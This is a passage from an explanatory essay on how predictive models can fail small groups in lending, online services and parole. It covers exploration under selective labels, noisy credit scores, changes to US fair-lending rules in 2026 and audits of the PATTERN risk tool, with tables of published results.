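Keswani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this procedure stays within the cap and eventually performs about as well as the best model that does so. They assume that the lender's original rule already met the cap and approved some minimum proportion of applicants. They also assume that each round has more applicants than there are possible combinations of features. This is hard to satisfy when there are many features, but grouping similar people can relax the requirement.

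The table shows results from data on about 251,000 Californians, with an income above $50,000 standing in for creditworthiness, and from German credit records on 1,000 people. Approving a creditworthy applicant earned 200, and approving an uncreditworthy one cost 500. The row for Keswani and colleagues shows results for the version with extra exploration of neglected groups.

| Method | California: revenue per round | California: bad risks among approved | Germany: revenue per round | Germany: bad risks among approved |
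|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's outcome visible | 75,700 | 14% | 9,700 | 15% |
| No deliberate exploration | 71,100 | 14% | 8,700 | 13% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 74,700 | 15% | 9,400 | 11% |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | 44,900 | 12% | 9,700 | 24% |

Capped exploration and a model that never explored both earned most of what full information would have earned. Their earnings differed by well under the standard error, which was about 12,000 in California and 4,300 in Germany. Without the extra exploration of neglected groups, the method earned only 71,500 in California and 6,400 in Germany. These results are stronger evidence that exploration can have little effect on earnings than that it increases them.

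Trial loans to a small group should be especially cheap relative to the rest of the business. If the lender approves 6,000 members of the majority and makes 100 trial loans in S, the trial adds at most 1.6 percentage points to its overall default rate, even if every trial borrower defaults.

### When users leave by choice

Groups can also disappear from the data because their members give up on a system that works badly for them. A speech recogniser that makes more errors with a minority accent may lose those users, and their recordings then drop out of its next training set. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this process with the equation

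λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, and Rₖ is the group's average loss under the current model. The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises, and bₖ is the number of new users per round. The developer retrains the model each round to minimise average loss over the current users, so a group that shrinks also loses weight in training.

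Hashimoto and colleagues then work out when a small disparity will grow. For two groups of equal size with the same loss R, their condition comes down to

ν(R) + |ν′(R)| × s > 1,

where |ν′(R)| is the rate at which extra loss drives users away. The term s measures the conflict between the groups. It is the rate at which one group's loss falls when that group grows by some small proportion and the other shrinks by the same proportion.

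In the simplest example, one group wants the number 1, the other wants −1, and the system must give everyone the same number. The loss is the squared distance from what a user wants. With equal groups, the best answer is 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. If the fraction who stay is e^(−R), then ν and |ν′| are both about 0.37 and s is 2, so the sum ν + s|ν′| is about 1.10, and any small imbalance grows by about 10% per round. If the system could serve each group without affecting the other, s would be zero and the sum would equal the fraction of users who stay. The imbalance would shrink as long as that fraction was below 1.

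Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two groups with 1,000 new users each per round, starting with equal numbers and similar accuracy. One straight-line rule classified both groups well, but the best line for either group alone was no better than chance for the other. In most runs, random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, so retraining favoured the larger group, and accuracy for the smaller one collapsed after about 300 rounds.

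Their evidence from real people is less direct. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets with varying proportions of African-American English and Standard American English. They then asked 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets each in one of the dialects, rate the system and say whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate later rounds. For African-American English, ordinary training led to a median satisfaction of 3.7 out of 5 and a retention rate of 0.70. A training method that guards against high losses in any group raised these to 4.0 and 0.85, with slightly lower figures for Standard American English. The workers typed assigned tweets, and the researchers did not observe real users leaving over several rounds. The experiment therefore supports the individual steps of the model more than the whole loop.

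### Who bears the cost of exploration

In the running example, 46 of the 100 people who receive trial loans default, and a refusal would have spared them the consequences. The loans mainly benefit later applicants. When a court explores by releasing defendants, other people may become victims of crime. Kilbertus and colleagues call full randomisation unethical or unacceptable in practice and leave open how to explore ethically.

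Refusing everyone also harms applicants, though the objection is a strong one against careless exploration. In every cohort, the lender turns away 180 people with good rent records who would have repaid. Unlike the one-time trial, these refusals continue for as long as the lender learns nothing.

The lender can also reduce the harm. A trial of 25 loans would lead to 11 or 12 defaults instead of 46, and smaller loans would make each default less damaging. If the lender suspects that rent records matter, it could lend only to 40 members with good records. It would earn 80 units if it is right and about four default, but lose 64 if these borrowers repay at the group's average rate. Either way, it would learn nothing about the members without good records, some of whom may be likely to repay for reasons that nobody has recorded.

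### What stops the loop

The loop breaks if enough members of the group are approved in the ordinary course of business, as in Komiyama and Noda's case with equal numbers of candidates, or if something learned from majority borrowers also holds for S. Otherwise, more records from the same approved borrowers will not break it, and neither will heavier weights, since a weight has no effect on a group with no records.

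Komiyama and Noda propose that a government subsidise the hiring of workers whose skill is uncertain, so that firms record outcomes they would otherwise miss. The subsidy is the difference between a worker's estimated skill and the highest skill that is still plausible given the data, so it shrinks as firms hire more people from the group. It can end once there are enough records for ordinary hiring to correct the remaining errors. In their model, the total cost of a temporary subsidy hardly rises with the number of firms.

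They also examine the Rooney Rule, an American football policy that requires teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. In their version, each firm interviews one candidate from each group. An interview gives an undervalued candidate a chance to do unexpectedly well, but only if it reveals enough about skill. A permanent rule can also exclude stronger candidates, because the second-best majority candidate gets no interview but may be better than the best minority candidate. In their simulation, ending the rule after 100 hires led to better and fairer hiring than never having it.

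A lender that refuses to experiment can still account for its uncertainty about the applicants it refuses. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues have the lender set a range for each refused applicant's repayment probability and train against the worst case within it. In their lending simulation, the results came close to those from training with everyone's outcomes. The method's guarantee weakens as the lender refuses more people and as the ranges widen. It therefore offers little protection to a group like S, which the lender refuses entirely and knows little about, until the lender gets better information.

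## Lending: neglect by the model or sparse credit records

The lender in the running example could fail group S by training a model that makes poor use of rent records, or by having no rent records to train on. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, asked whether American credit scores predict default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants and, if so, whether the scoring models or the credit records are responsible. They used credit records on 50 million consumers from 2009 to 2017.

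### Measuring how well scores work

The records came from the credit bureau TransUnion and included VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Blattner and Nelson combined them with a marketing database, which let them estimate each person's race or ethnicity from name and address. They grouped all ethnic and racial minorities together and defined the low-income group as the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes.

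Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, which is a case of the selective labels problem, so Blattner and Nelson looked at their other debts. For the 91% of rejected applicants who had some other form of credit, they checked whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who defaulted on another loan also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with about 4% of the rest. But about two-thirds of those who fell behind on their mortgage had not defaulted on anything else, so this substitute measure misses many risky borrowers.

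Blattner and Nelson's main measure was AUC, here the chance that a score ranks someone who will repay as safer than someone who will default. VantageScore's AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for everyone else, a difference of 7%. It was 0.787 for low-income applicants and 0.868 for those with higher incomes, a difference of 9%. These percentages understate the gaps because random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The score's advantage over guessing was 16% smaller for minority applicants and 22% smaller for low-income applicants.

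### Testing the model for neglect

Blattner and Nelson call errors from the way a model learns *modelling bias* and errors from the underlying records *data bias*. Modelling bias could arise because two groups with different patterns have to share one rule, which a separate model for each group would fix. It could also arise because the larger group dominates the training data, which giving both groups equal weight in training would fix. If neglect during training were the main cause of the gap, at least one of these changes should narrow it.

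To find out, they trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, of whom 22.9% belonged to minorities and 28.3% had low incomes. They used logistic regression with 35 credit-file features, and two more flexible methods, both built from many decision trees, with 219 features. The table shows how much lower the AUC was for each disadvantaged group than for other applicants.

| Group and method | One model for everyone | Separate models | Equal weights |
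|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, logistic regression | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| Minority, random forest | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Minority, boosted trees | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Low income, logistic regression | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| Low income, random forest | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Low income, boosted trees | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

Neither remedy narrowed any gap by more than 0.003. Switching from logistic regression to boosted trees improved predictions for minority applicants about as much as for everyone else, raising the AUC from 0.786 to 0.840 for minority applicants and from 0.835 to 0.887 for the rest.

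The most likely explanation is that the same patterns hold in both groups, a case Hardt excluded from his argument about minorities and sample size. When Blattner and Nelson compared the separate models, they found that similar features mattered in similar ways. They also considered two other explanations. A flexible model might already have inferred group membership and learned a separate rule for each group, but logistic regression is worse at this and gained no more from separate models. The separate models might also have lost as much from smaller samples as they gained in fit. But training the majority's model on as few records as the minority's reduced its accuracy very little, so small samples were probably not cancelling out a benefit.

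### What the credit files contain

The contents of the files mattered much more. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The AUC was also 0.72 for people who had once fallen at least 90 days behind on a loan and 0.82 for those who had never defaulted. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have such a default on file.

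To combine these effects, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types by their default history, whether their file was thin or thick, and whether a thick file included a mortgage. A file was thin if it had fewer than nine accounts over the person's lifetime or less than ten years of history. Averaged over the types, the AUC was 0.054 lower for minority applicants. Differences in how common each type was in the two groups accounted for 0.025 of this gap, or 46%. For low-income applicants, such differences accounted for 0.035 of the 0.066 gap, or 53%.

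Similar shares of minority applicants (about 14%) and other applicants (15%) had a thin credit file with no defaults. The large differences were in thin files with a serious default, which 24% of minority applicants and 11% of others had, and in thick, clean files with a mortgage, which 11% of minority applicants and 25% of others had. Many of the applicants who are hard to score have a short credit record that includes a default, not a blank one.

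The rest of the gap was mostly among people with clean files. For thin, clean files, the AUC was 0.752 for minority applicants and 0.827 for others. One possible reason is that disadvantaged borrowers more often use payday lenders, which may not report defaults to the main bureaus. Blattner and Nelson tested this by adding payday-loan records from another bureau, but the gap did not narrow. They also suggest that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, which would make a first default harder to predict. If so, part of the gap is noise that fuller credit records would not remove.

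Blattner and Nelson acknowledge that this calculation is rough. It shows that uninformative files and low AUCs occur together, but other differences between the applicants could affect both.

### If every score were equally precise

A low AUC can come from a noisy score or from a narrow spread of true risks within a group. If everyone in a group had the same true probability of repaying, even perfect scores would have an AUC of 0.5. To separate these causes and estimate how noise affects lending, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender. The lender sees a credit score and a second signal that stands for everything else it knows, such as the applicant's debts relative to income. Both signals are noisy, so the lender combines them with the group's average, as Phelps's employer does with a test score. It then approves anyone whose estimated risk is low enough.

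To fit the model, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how often borrowers who only just got a loan went on to default. They used examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law meant to encourage banks to lend in every part of their communities. Banks lend more freely shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans before an examination and three extra borrowers default, the default rate for its marginal borrowers is 30%. Among the refinancing loans they studied, the marginal default rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. They therefore found no sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard, although the margins of error were several percentage points wide.

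In the fitted model, the noise in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Blattner and Nelson then calculated what would happen if each disadvantaged group's scores became as precise as everyone else's while applicants' true risks stayed the same.

| Group | Approved now | Approved with equal precision | Approval gap now | Approval gap with equal precision |
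|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 37.4% | 45.4% | 17.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Low income | 35.7% | 36.5% | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |

Equally precise scores would close nearly half of the approval gap for minority applicants. The share of refused minority applicants who should have been approved would fall from 9.7% to 6.0%. The gap for low-income applicants would hardly change, and the share of those refused who should have been approved would rise from 6.2% to 8.6%. More precise scores would mainly stop lenders from approving low-income applicants who were bad risks.

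The two groups probably differ because the low-income group's scores were only about 1.2 times as noisy as those of higher-income people, while its members' true risks were much more alike. The group's low AUC therefore seems to result more from similar risks than from poor information. The estimates for this group are also less reliable, because the examinations affected lending to it less clearly.

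These predictions come from a model that relies on simplifying assumptions, such as perfect competition between lenders, and no lender has tried the change. The same model also suggests that information beyond credit scores reduces mistaken refusals. If lenders had only credit scores, mistaken refusals would rise from 9.7% to 14.0% of all refusals for minority applicants, and from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants.

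Blattner and Nelson suggest that noisy credit scores can perpetuate themselves, which they call *credit score hysteresis*. Hysteresis is the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone. People who cannot get loans build up less informative credit files, which make their future scores less precise and their future applications harder to approve. This loop could continue even if every lender stopped discriminating and every model made the best possible use of its data. Blattner and Nelson's results support each step, but they did not follow refused applicants over time to measure how much of today's gap comes from earlier refusals.

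### Much smaller groups

The results are good evidence against one form of neglect in one market, but much weaker evidence about groups as small as S. The training data included about 83,600 minority applicants, enough to estimate a rule with 35 features very precisely. Giving the minority half the total weight only about doubled its influence, but the same change would have increased the influence of a group with a 5% share tenfold.

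Grouping all minorities together could also hide neglect of the smaller ones. A community that made up 0.1% of applicants would have had only about 365 people in the training data, and a model could fit them badly without noticeably changing the minority average. Recent immigrants are a plausible example. American credit bureaus generally do not receive foreign credit histories, so an immigrant with twenty years of repaid loans may look the same in the data as someone who has never borrowed.

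Neglect can also happen before training, as when the lender in the running example decides not to buy rent records. Blattner and Nelson tested only models that used features a credit bureau had already chosen to collect, so a gap caused by such a decision would count as data bias under their method.

Blattner and Nelson's data are also old, ending in 2017. Lenders' current models may make better or worse use of the same files.

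### Newer evidence on credit records

The latest official count of Americans without a usable credit record comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that regulates consumer lending. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, estimated that 2.7% of adults, or about 7 million people, had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had records that a standard model could not score because they contained too little information or no recent activity. The two groups total about 32 million people.

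Kambara also corrected a widely quoted CFPB estimate of the share of adults with no credit record in 2010, from 11% to about 5.8%. The older data omitted people whose files contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of the people affected were reclassified as having a record that could not produce a score, so the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010 fell only slightly, from 19.3% to 18.4%. By 2020 it was 12.5%. The update does not include a breakdown of these figures by race.

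*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) uses credit records linked to census and tax data on more than 25 million people. About 91% of Americans have a credit file by the age of 30, and this share hardly varies by race or parental income. Young adults in different groups also open accounts at similar rates at first, but their files soon diverge. By 30, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of white Americans have a debt at least 90 days overdue on their record. The most common source is an unpaid bill for something like a phone or electricity, rather than a loan.

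These findings complicate the idea that minority borrowers get worse scores because bureaus have too little data on them. Bakker and colleagues conclude that missed payments explain most of the gap in average scores, and that features such as being an authorised user on a parent's credit card explain much less. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Credit Scores and Length of Credit History*, a 2025 conference paper, puts more emphasis on the length of the record. It found large racial and ethnic differences in length, and that Black consumers less often used joint accounts or authorised-user status to build a longer history. Both accounts could be right, since a borrower with only a few years of data may also have a missed payment, such as an unpaid phone bill.

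Bakker and colleagues also tested calibration, using the newer VantageScore 4.0. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell behind on a debt within four years, compared with 47% of white borrowers. On average, the score made Black borrowers look safer than they were. One might expect the opposite if scores simply undervalued a disadvantaged group.

Noise alone could produce this pattern. When a score is noisy, the best estimate of a person's risk is closer to their group's average than the score suggests, so people with the same score will default more often in a group with a higher average default rate. Blattner and Nelson (2021) reported a similar pattern and reproduced it in simulations with noisy but otherwise unbiased scores. According to Bakker and colleagues, a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's work found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants,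 so the evidence is mixed.

Calibrating the scores for each race would lower Black borrowers' scores, including those of the 39% in this example who kept up with their payments. Using better information to make the scores more precise could instead separate these borrowers from the rest, so the two changes can affect the same score very differently.

The way researchers identify race can also change how much bias they find. The company behind VantageScore, which used postcodes to estimate race, reported in 2022 that its score showed no racial bias. Bakker and colleagues reproduced this result, then found that it came mainly from using postcodes. Blattner and Nelson's method uses names as well as addresses, but it still misclassifies some people, which would usually make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

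### Alternative data for people with thin files

Lenders who struggle to score someone from a credit file can use *alternative data*, such as rent and utility payments, bank-account cash flows, and records of mobile-phone use. Payday-loan records did not narrow the gap in Blattner and Nelson's test, which is a reason for caution. A new source helps only if it distinguishes between people who look the same in the existing file, as rent records do in S. Payday borrowers tend to have missed payments on ordinary loans as well, so their payday records may have added little.

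Lenders in East Africa rely on such data much more heavily. In 2021, fewer than half of adults in Tanzania, Rwanda and Uganda had an account at a financial institution, so people outside the formal system are the majority there. Lenders lack records on them because of how the financial system developed, and giving a minority more weight would not address the problem.

Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, used survey data from these three countries and Kenya. Their features included phone access, type of job, age, sex and education. They started with logistic regression, whose workings a regulator can inspect, and added a more flexible model to correct its errors. The combination had an AUC of 0.869, compared with about 0.854 for logistic regression alone.

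This is only indirect evidence that alternative data would improve lending. The models predicted whether people had a bank account, not whether they repaid a loan, because no public African dataset on defaults recorded the group characteristics the researchers wanted to study. The comparison also measures the benefit of a more flexible model, not of the phone data. Kanziga and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Latin America, where call records helped predict who would repay small loans.

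They were mainly concerned with whether lenders could explain the resulting scores. They called a prediction opaque when the flexible model's correction was large relative to the simple model's prediction. The share of people who received opaque predictions was 18 percentage points higher in rural areas than in urban ones. The difference was 32 points between people with at most a primary education and those with more schooling, while men and women hardly differed. Someone with an opaque score may find it harder to learn why a lender refused them.

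Part of this difference may come from how they measured opacity. They divided the simple model's prediction by the sum of that prediction and the size of the correction, and called the result opaque if it was below 0.7. With a correction of 0.05, a simple-model prediction of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.92, while a prediction of 0.1 gives 0.67, so only the second result counts as opaque. Groups with low rates of account ownership will tend to have low simple-model predictions, and so more opaque scores. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours people with high predictions, and suggest an alternative scale for future work.

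### What American lenders may use

An American lender could not legally use some of the features in the East African models, such as sex and marital status. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally banned discrimination by sex or marital status. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy organisation, says the law later expanded to cover race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other things.

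The Act prohibits *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Blattner and Nelson explain that this prevents developers from using data on protected-group membership to build a credit model. A lender therefore could not adopt the separate models for minority applicants that Blattner and Nelson tested. Their results suggest that the ban reduces accuracy very little for minorities as a whole. It could reduce accuracy more for a small group in which a feature has an unusual meaning, unless the model can learn the difference from other permitted features.

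A second legal theory, *disparate impact*, concerns practices that look neutral but have unequal effects. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes it as a ban on policies with discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. This theory fits neglect better, because a lender that overlooks a small group seldom means to harm it.

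Federal regulators no longer accept the disparate-impact theory under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the change took effect on 21 July, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that the agency had never before said that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. According to KPMG (2026), the agency argues that the Act's phrase "on the basis of" does not refer to an action's effects.

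Opponents have filed at least two lawsuits. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. The alliance argues that lenders can now use models that needlessly exclude creditworthy people as long as nobody can prove intent to discriminate. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts. Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing that day.

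Some states are moving the other way. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging in federal court. The association says the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That objection is weaker where a lender could reduce a disparity by buying better information on everyone, such as rent records.

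Restoring the federal effects test would not make every case of neglect unlawful. A lender would have an obvious business reason not to buy rent records that cost 1,000 units and would earn it only 400. It would have a harder time defending that decision if the records cost 100. The law would protect S only if its members shared a protected characteristic or the lender's practice also harmed a group whose members did.

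The new rule also affects lenders that want to learn more about a neglected group by lending to it. *Special purpose credit programmes* allow lenders to design loans for people who have had trouble getting credit. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies. An existing programme, run by the bank Wells Fargo, is also under federal housing investigation. California joined other states in opposing the investigation on 18 November, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026). A lender could instead offer trial loans to anyone with a thin file, without considering race or sex. This would produce new repayment records for a small minority only if enough of its members had thin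 files and applied.

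## Parole and early release: risk scores for small prisoner groups

Prison systems also sort people by predicted risk, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues list early parole among the decisions that such predictions inform. The scores predict reoffending, so a high score counts against a person. A score that is too high can keep someone in prison for years, and one that is too low can free someone who goes on to hurt people.

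Some groups in prison are very small. In the latest official study of releases from US federal prisons, 13% of the people were women and 0.6% were Native American women.

### From points to release dates

Many risk tools are simple point scales. The US federal prison system uses one called PATTERN, which the Justice Department developed under the First Step Act of 2018. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) includes the full scoring guide. On the general scale for men, a 35-year-old gets 21 points for his age and 16 for a medium-length criminal record. He loses 2 points for a high school diploma, 6 for not needing drug treatment and 3 for completing one prison programme, which leaves him with 26. A 24-year-old with a longer record and the same deductions has 56.

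Each man's total places him in one of four bands. The last column of the table gives the share who were rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years of release.

| Band | Points (men, general scale) | Share of men | Rearrested or returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Low | 6 to 39 | 42% | 31% |
| Medium | 40 to 54 | 24% | 59% |
| High | 55 to 109 | 24% | 78% |

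Bands discard some of the information in the score. A man with 6 points and a man with 39 are both rated low risk, while a man with 40 is rated medium risk. When a 40-year-old with 42 points turns 41, his score drops to 35, which moves him into the low band.

The bands affect how soon people leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, and the credits bring forward supervised release or a move to home confinement or a halfway house. Those in the minimum or low band on both the general scale and a separate scale for violence can earn 15 days, provided their risk does not rise over two consecutive assessments. Over 1,080 days, the higher rate adds up to 180 days of credit. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that people in the medium and high bands must petition the warden before their credits count.

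### Rearrest as a biased label

PATTERN's general scale predicts rearrest or return to custody, not reoffending itself. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, but police catch half of the reoffenders in the first group and three-quarters in the second. The records show 20 rearrests in the first group and 30 in the second. A tool that fits these records perfectly will rate the second group as riskier, and an audit against the same records will not detect the error. The heavier policing also raises the second group's scores because past convictions add points.

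The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, acknowledges this concern. In 2023 the prison bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to record reconvictions instead of rearrests. This would exclude arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, but the data would still omit offences that the police never detected.

### How a small group ends up in one band

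A tool can also fail a small group even when every arrest record is accurate. Suppose a prison system uses the records of 950 men and 50 women to build a tool with one item, the number of earlier convictions. Half of the men have few convictions and a 0.2 chance of rearrest, and the other half have many and a 0.6 chance. The tool therefore has a low-risk band and a high-risk band, which work well for men.

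Of the 50 women, 46 (92%) have few convictions and are therefore in the low band. Their risk differs by drug dependence, which does not improve prediction among the men. The 16 who are dependent each have a 0.55 chance of rearrest, and the other 30 each have a 0.10 chance. About 14 of the 50 women will be rearrested, including about 12 from the low band.

Adding drug dependence to the tool for these women would lower the average squared error over all 1,000 people by 0.002. That is less than the 0.005 penalty for an extra question in the earlier decision-tree example, so a learner with that penalty would leave drug dependence out.

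Here the error favours release. But suppose the small group comes from a heavily policed community, and 46 of its 50 members have many convictions for minor offences but the same chances of rearrest as the 46 women. The tool puts these 46 in the high band, so the 30 with a 0.10 chance of rearrest stay in prison with the rest.

A lopsided distribution across bands doesn't by itself show neglect. The prison may have had too few cases to detect the pattern, it may never have recorded drug dependence, or the members of the group may really have similar risks.

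### Untested tools: Ewert v. Canada

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used. One was the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which assessors also use to judge the risk of reoffending. The others were the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, the Static-99 and a version of the Violence Risk Scale for sex offenders. The tools' developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) records that scores from some of these tools influenced Ewert's security classification, his requests for escorted absences and whether the service would recommend him for parole.

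At trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that cultural differences probably made the tools less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but he could not say by how much. He thought the effect could be anywhere from tolerable to profound. A 2013 study had suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending among Indigenous people, but Hart gave it little weight, partly because its sample was small. The government's expert testified that the tools were valid, but the trial judge mostly preferred Hart's evidence.

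The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that he did not have to show this. Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The service had known since 2000 of the concern that the tools might be inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on them. It had studied some other tools and stopped using those for Indigenous prisoners. The two dissenting judges thought the law required only accurate record-keeping.

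A prisoner from a small group would find the Court of Appeal's standard very hard to meet, because it would take records that a national prison service can collect but a prisoner can't. Suppose a tool predicts that 30% of people in a risk band will reoffend, but the true rate among Indigenous people in that band is 20%. A study would need outcomes for about 150 Indigenous people in the band to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

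Ewert lost his constitutional claims because the evidence did not establish that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court noted that the tools might instead underestimate it, which would endanger the public. Nobody at trial measured how the tools performed on this group. The case is evidence of unrepresentative samples and of an institution's policy choice not to check the tools, but it is not evidence that optimizing for average performance made an algorithm less accurate for Indigenous people.

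The court declared that the service had broken the law and said it must at least research whether the tools were culturally biased if it wanted to keep using them. Depending on the results, the service might have to change how it used the tools with Indigenous prisoners or stop using them with that group. The court did not decide whether the tools are valid, and its judgment cannot show whether the service later did the research.

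### Measured differences: PATTERN

The US Justice Department has done the kind of checking that the Canadian court asked for. The National Institute of Justice's 2024 review covers 40,293 people who left federal prisons in the year to September 2019. The table shows how well the general scale predicted rearrest or return to custody within three years. AUC again measures how well the scores rank people by risk. The last column compares members of each group with white people of the same sex who had the same score. "Over" means that the group's members were rearrested or returned to custody less often, so the score overstated their relative risk.

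| Group | Number | Rearrested or returned | AUC | Prediction relative to white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 10,869 | 43% | 0.80 | – |
| Black men | 14,750 | 50% | 0.75 | Over by 7 points |
| Hispanic men | 7,514 | 42% | 0.77 | Over by 4 points |
| Native American men | 1,421 | 72% | 0.73 | Under by 13 points |
| Asian men | 582 | 28% | 0.86 | Over by 9 points |
| White women | 2,112 | 34% | 0.78 | – |
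| Black women | 1,237 | 27% | 0.78 | Over by 8 points |
| Hispanic women | 1,464 | 28% | 0.76 | Over by 4 points |
| Native American women | 248 | 55% | 0.73 | Under by 11 points |
| Asian women | 96 | 17% | 0.86 | Over by 10 points (not significant) |

Here too, small groups do not consistently get worse predictions. Asian men are the smallest group of men and have the highest AUC. The scale overstates their relative risk and understates the relative risk of Native American men, the next smallest group. In the low-risk band, 56% of Native American men were rearrested or returned to custody, compared with 32% of white men.

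Chance can't explain the result for Native American men. There were 1,421 of them, so the margin of error on their 72% rate is only about 2 percentage points, and earlier reviews found the same pattern. One possible cause is that the scale scores all men with the same set of points, which may fit some groups badly. It may also leave out facts that matter more for Native American men. Policing and supervision may also differ, so that the same behaviour more often leads to an arrest or a return to custody.

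The review did not refit the scale with more weight on a group or with separate points for it, as Blattner and Nelson did with credit scores, so it shows that predictions were unequal but not that the fitting neglected a group.

If biased arrests are part of the cause, correcting the scores could make matters worse. Raising Native American men's scores to match their arrest rate would move some of them out of the low band, and they would lose credits. That would be a mistake if their arrest rate is higher than the rate at which they actually reoffend.

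The violence scale puts 73% of Native American men in the medium or high band, compared with 35% of white men. Among men who were not arrested for violence in the next three years, the figures are 67% and 29%. Yet at a given score, the two groups had similar rates of violent rearrest. The scores are about right on average, but they are worse at distinguishing Native American men who are rearrested for violence from those who are not, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.79 for white men.

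One possible reason is that an item does little to tell a group's members apart when most of them get points for it. About 70% of the Native American men were serving time for a violent offence, compared with 28% of white men, and 43% had a record of serious violence in the past ten years, compared with 11% of white men. These items can add up to 21 points on a scale where the medium band starts at 25.

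Women have their own scales and cut-offs because their risk factors differ from men's. Separate scales are the obvious remedy for the problem with the invented tool with 50 women. The general scale has an AUC of 0.78 for both women and men. The violence scale, however, puts 92% of women in its two lower bands, and those bands contain 76% of the women who were later arrested for violence, compared with 22% of the men who were.

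Much of this difference arises because the outcome is rare. Only 285 of the 5,157 women (5.5%) were arrested for violence within three years. The arrest rate for violence was 1.9% in the minimum band and 7.3% in the low band, so the scale does distinguish between women in the two lower bands. But the rule on credits treats both bands alike, so the coarseness is partly a policy choice. The cut-offs are also a policy choice, and the Justice Department has already moved some of them in a way that reduced the tool's racial impact.

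Even the audit is unreliable for the smallest groups of women, because it has too little data on them. Only 28 of the Native American women and one of the Asian women were arrested for violence. The violence scale's AUC for Native American women was 0.63. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52, which is barely better than chance, to 0.73, which is close to the AUC for Native American men.

Everyone in the review had left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so the review cannot show how well the tool works now that it influences release. The law requires a new review every year. In January 2026, the latest PATTERN review on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' published list was still the one from August 2024.

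### A score as a barrier: Louisiana

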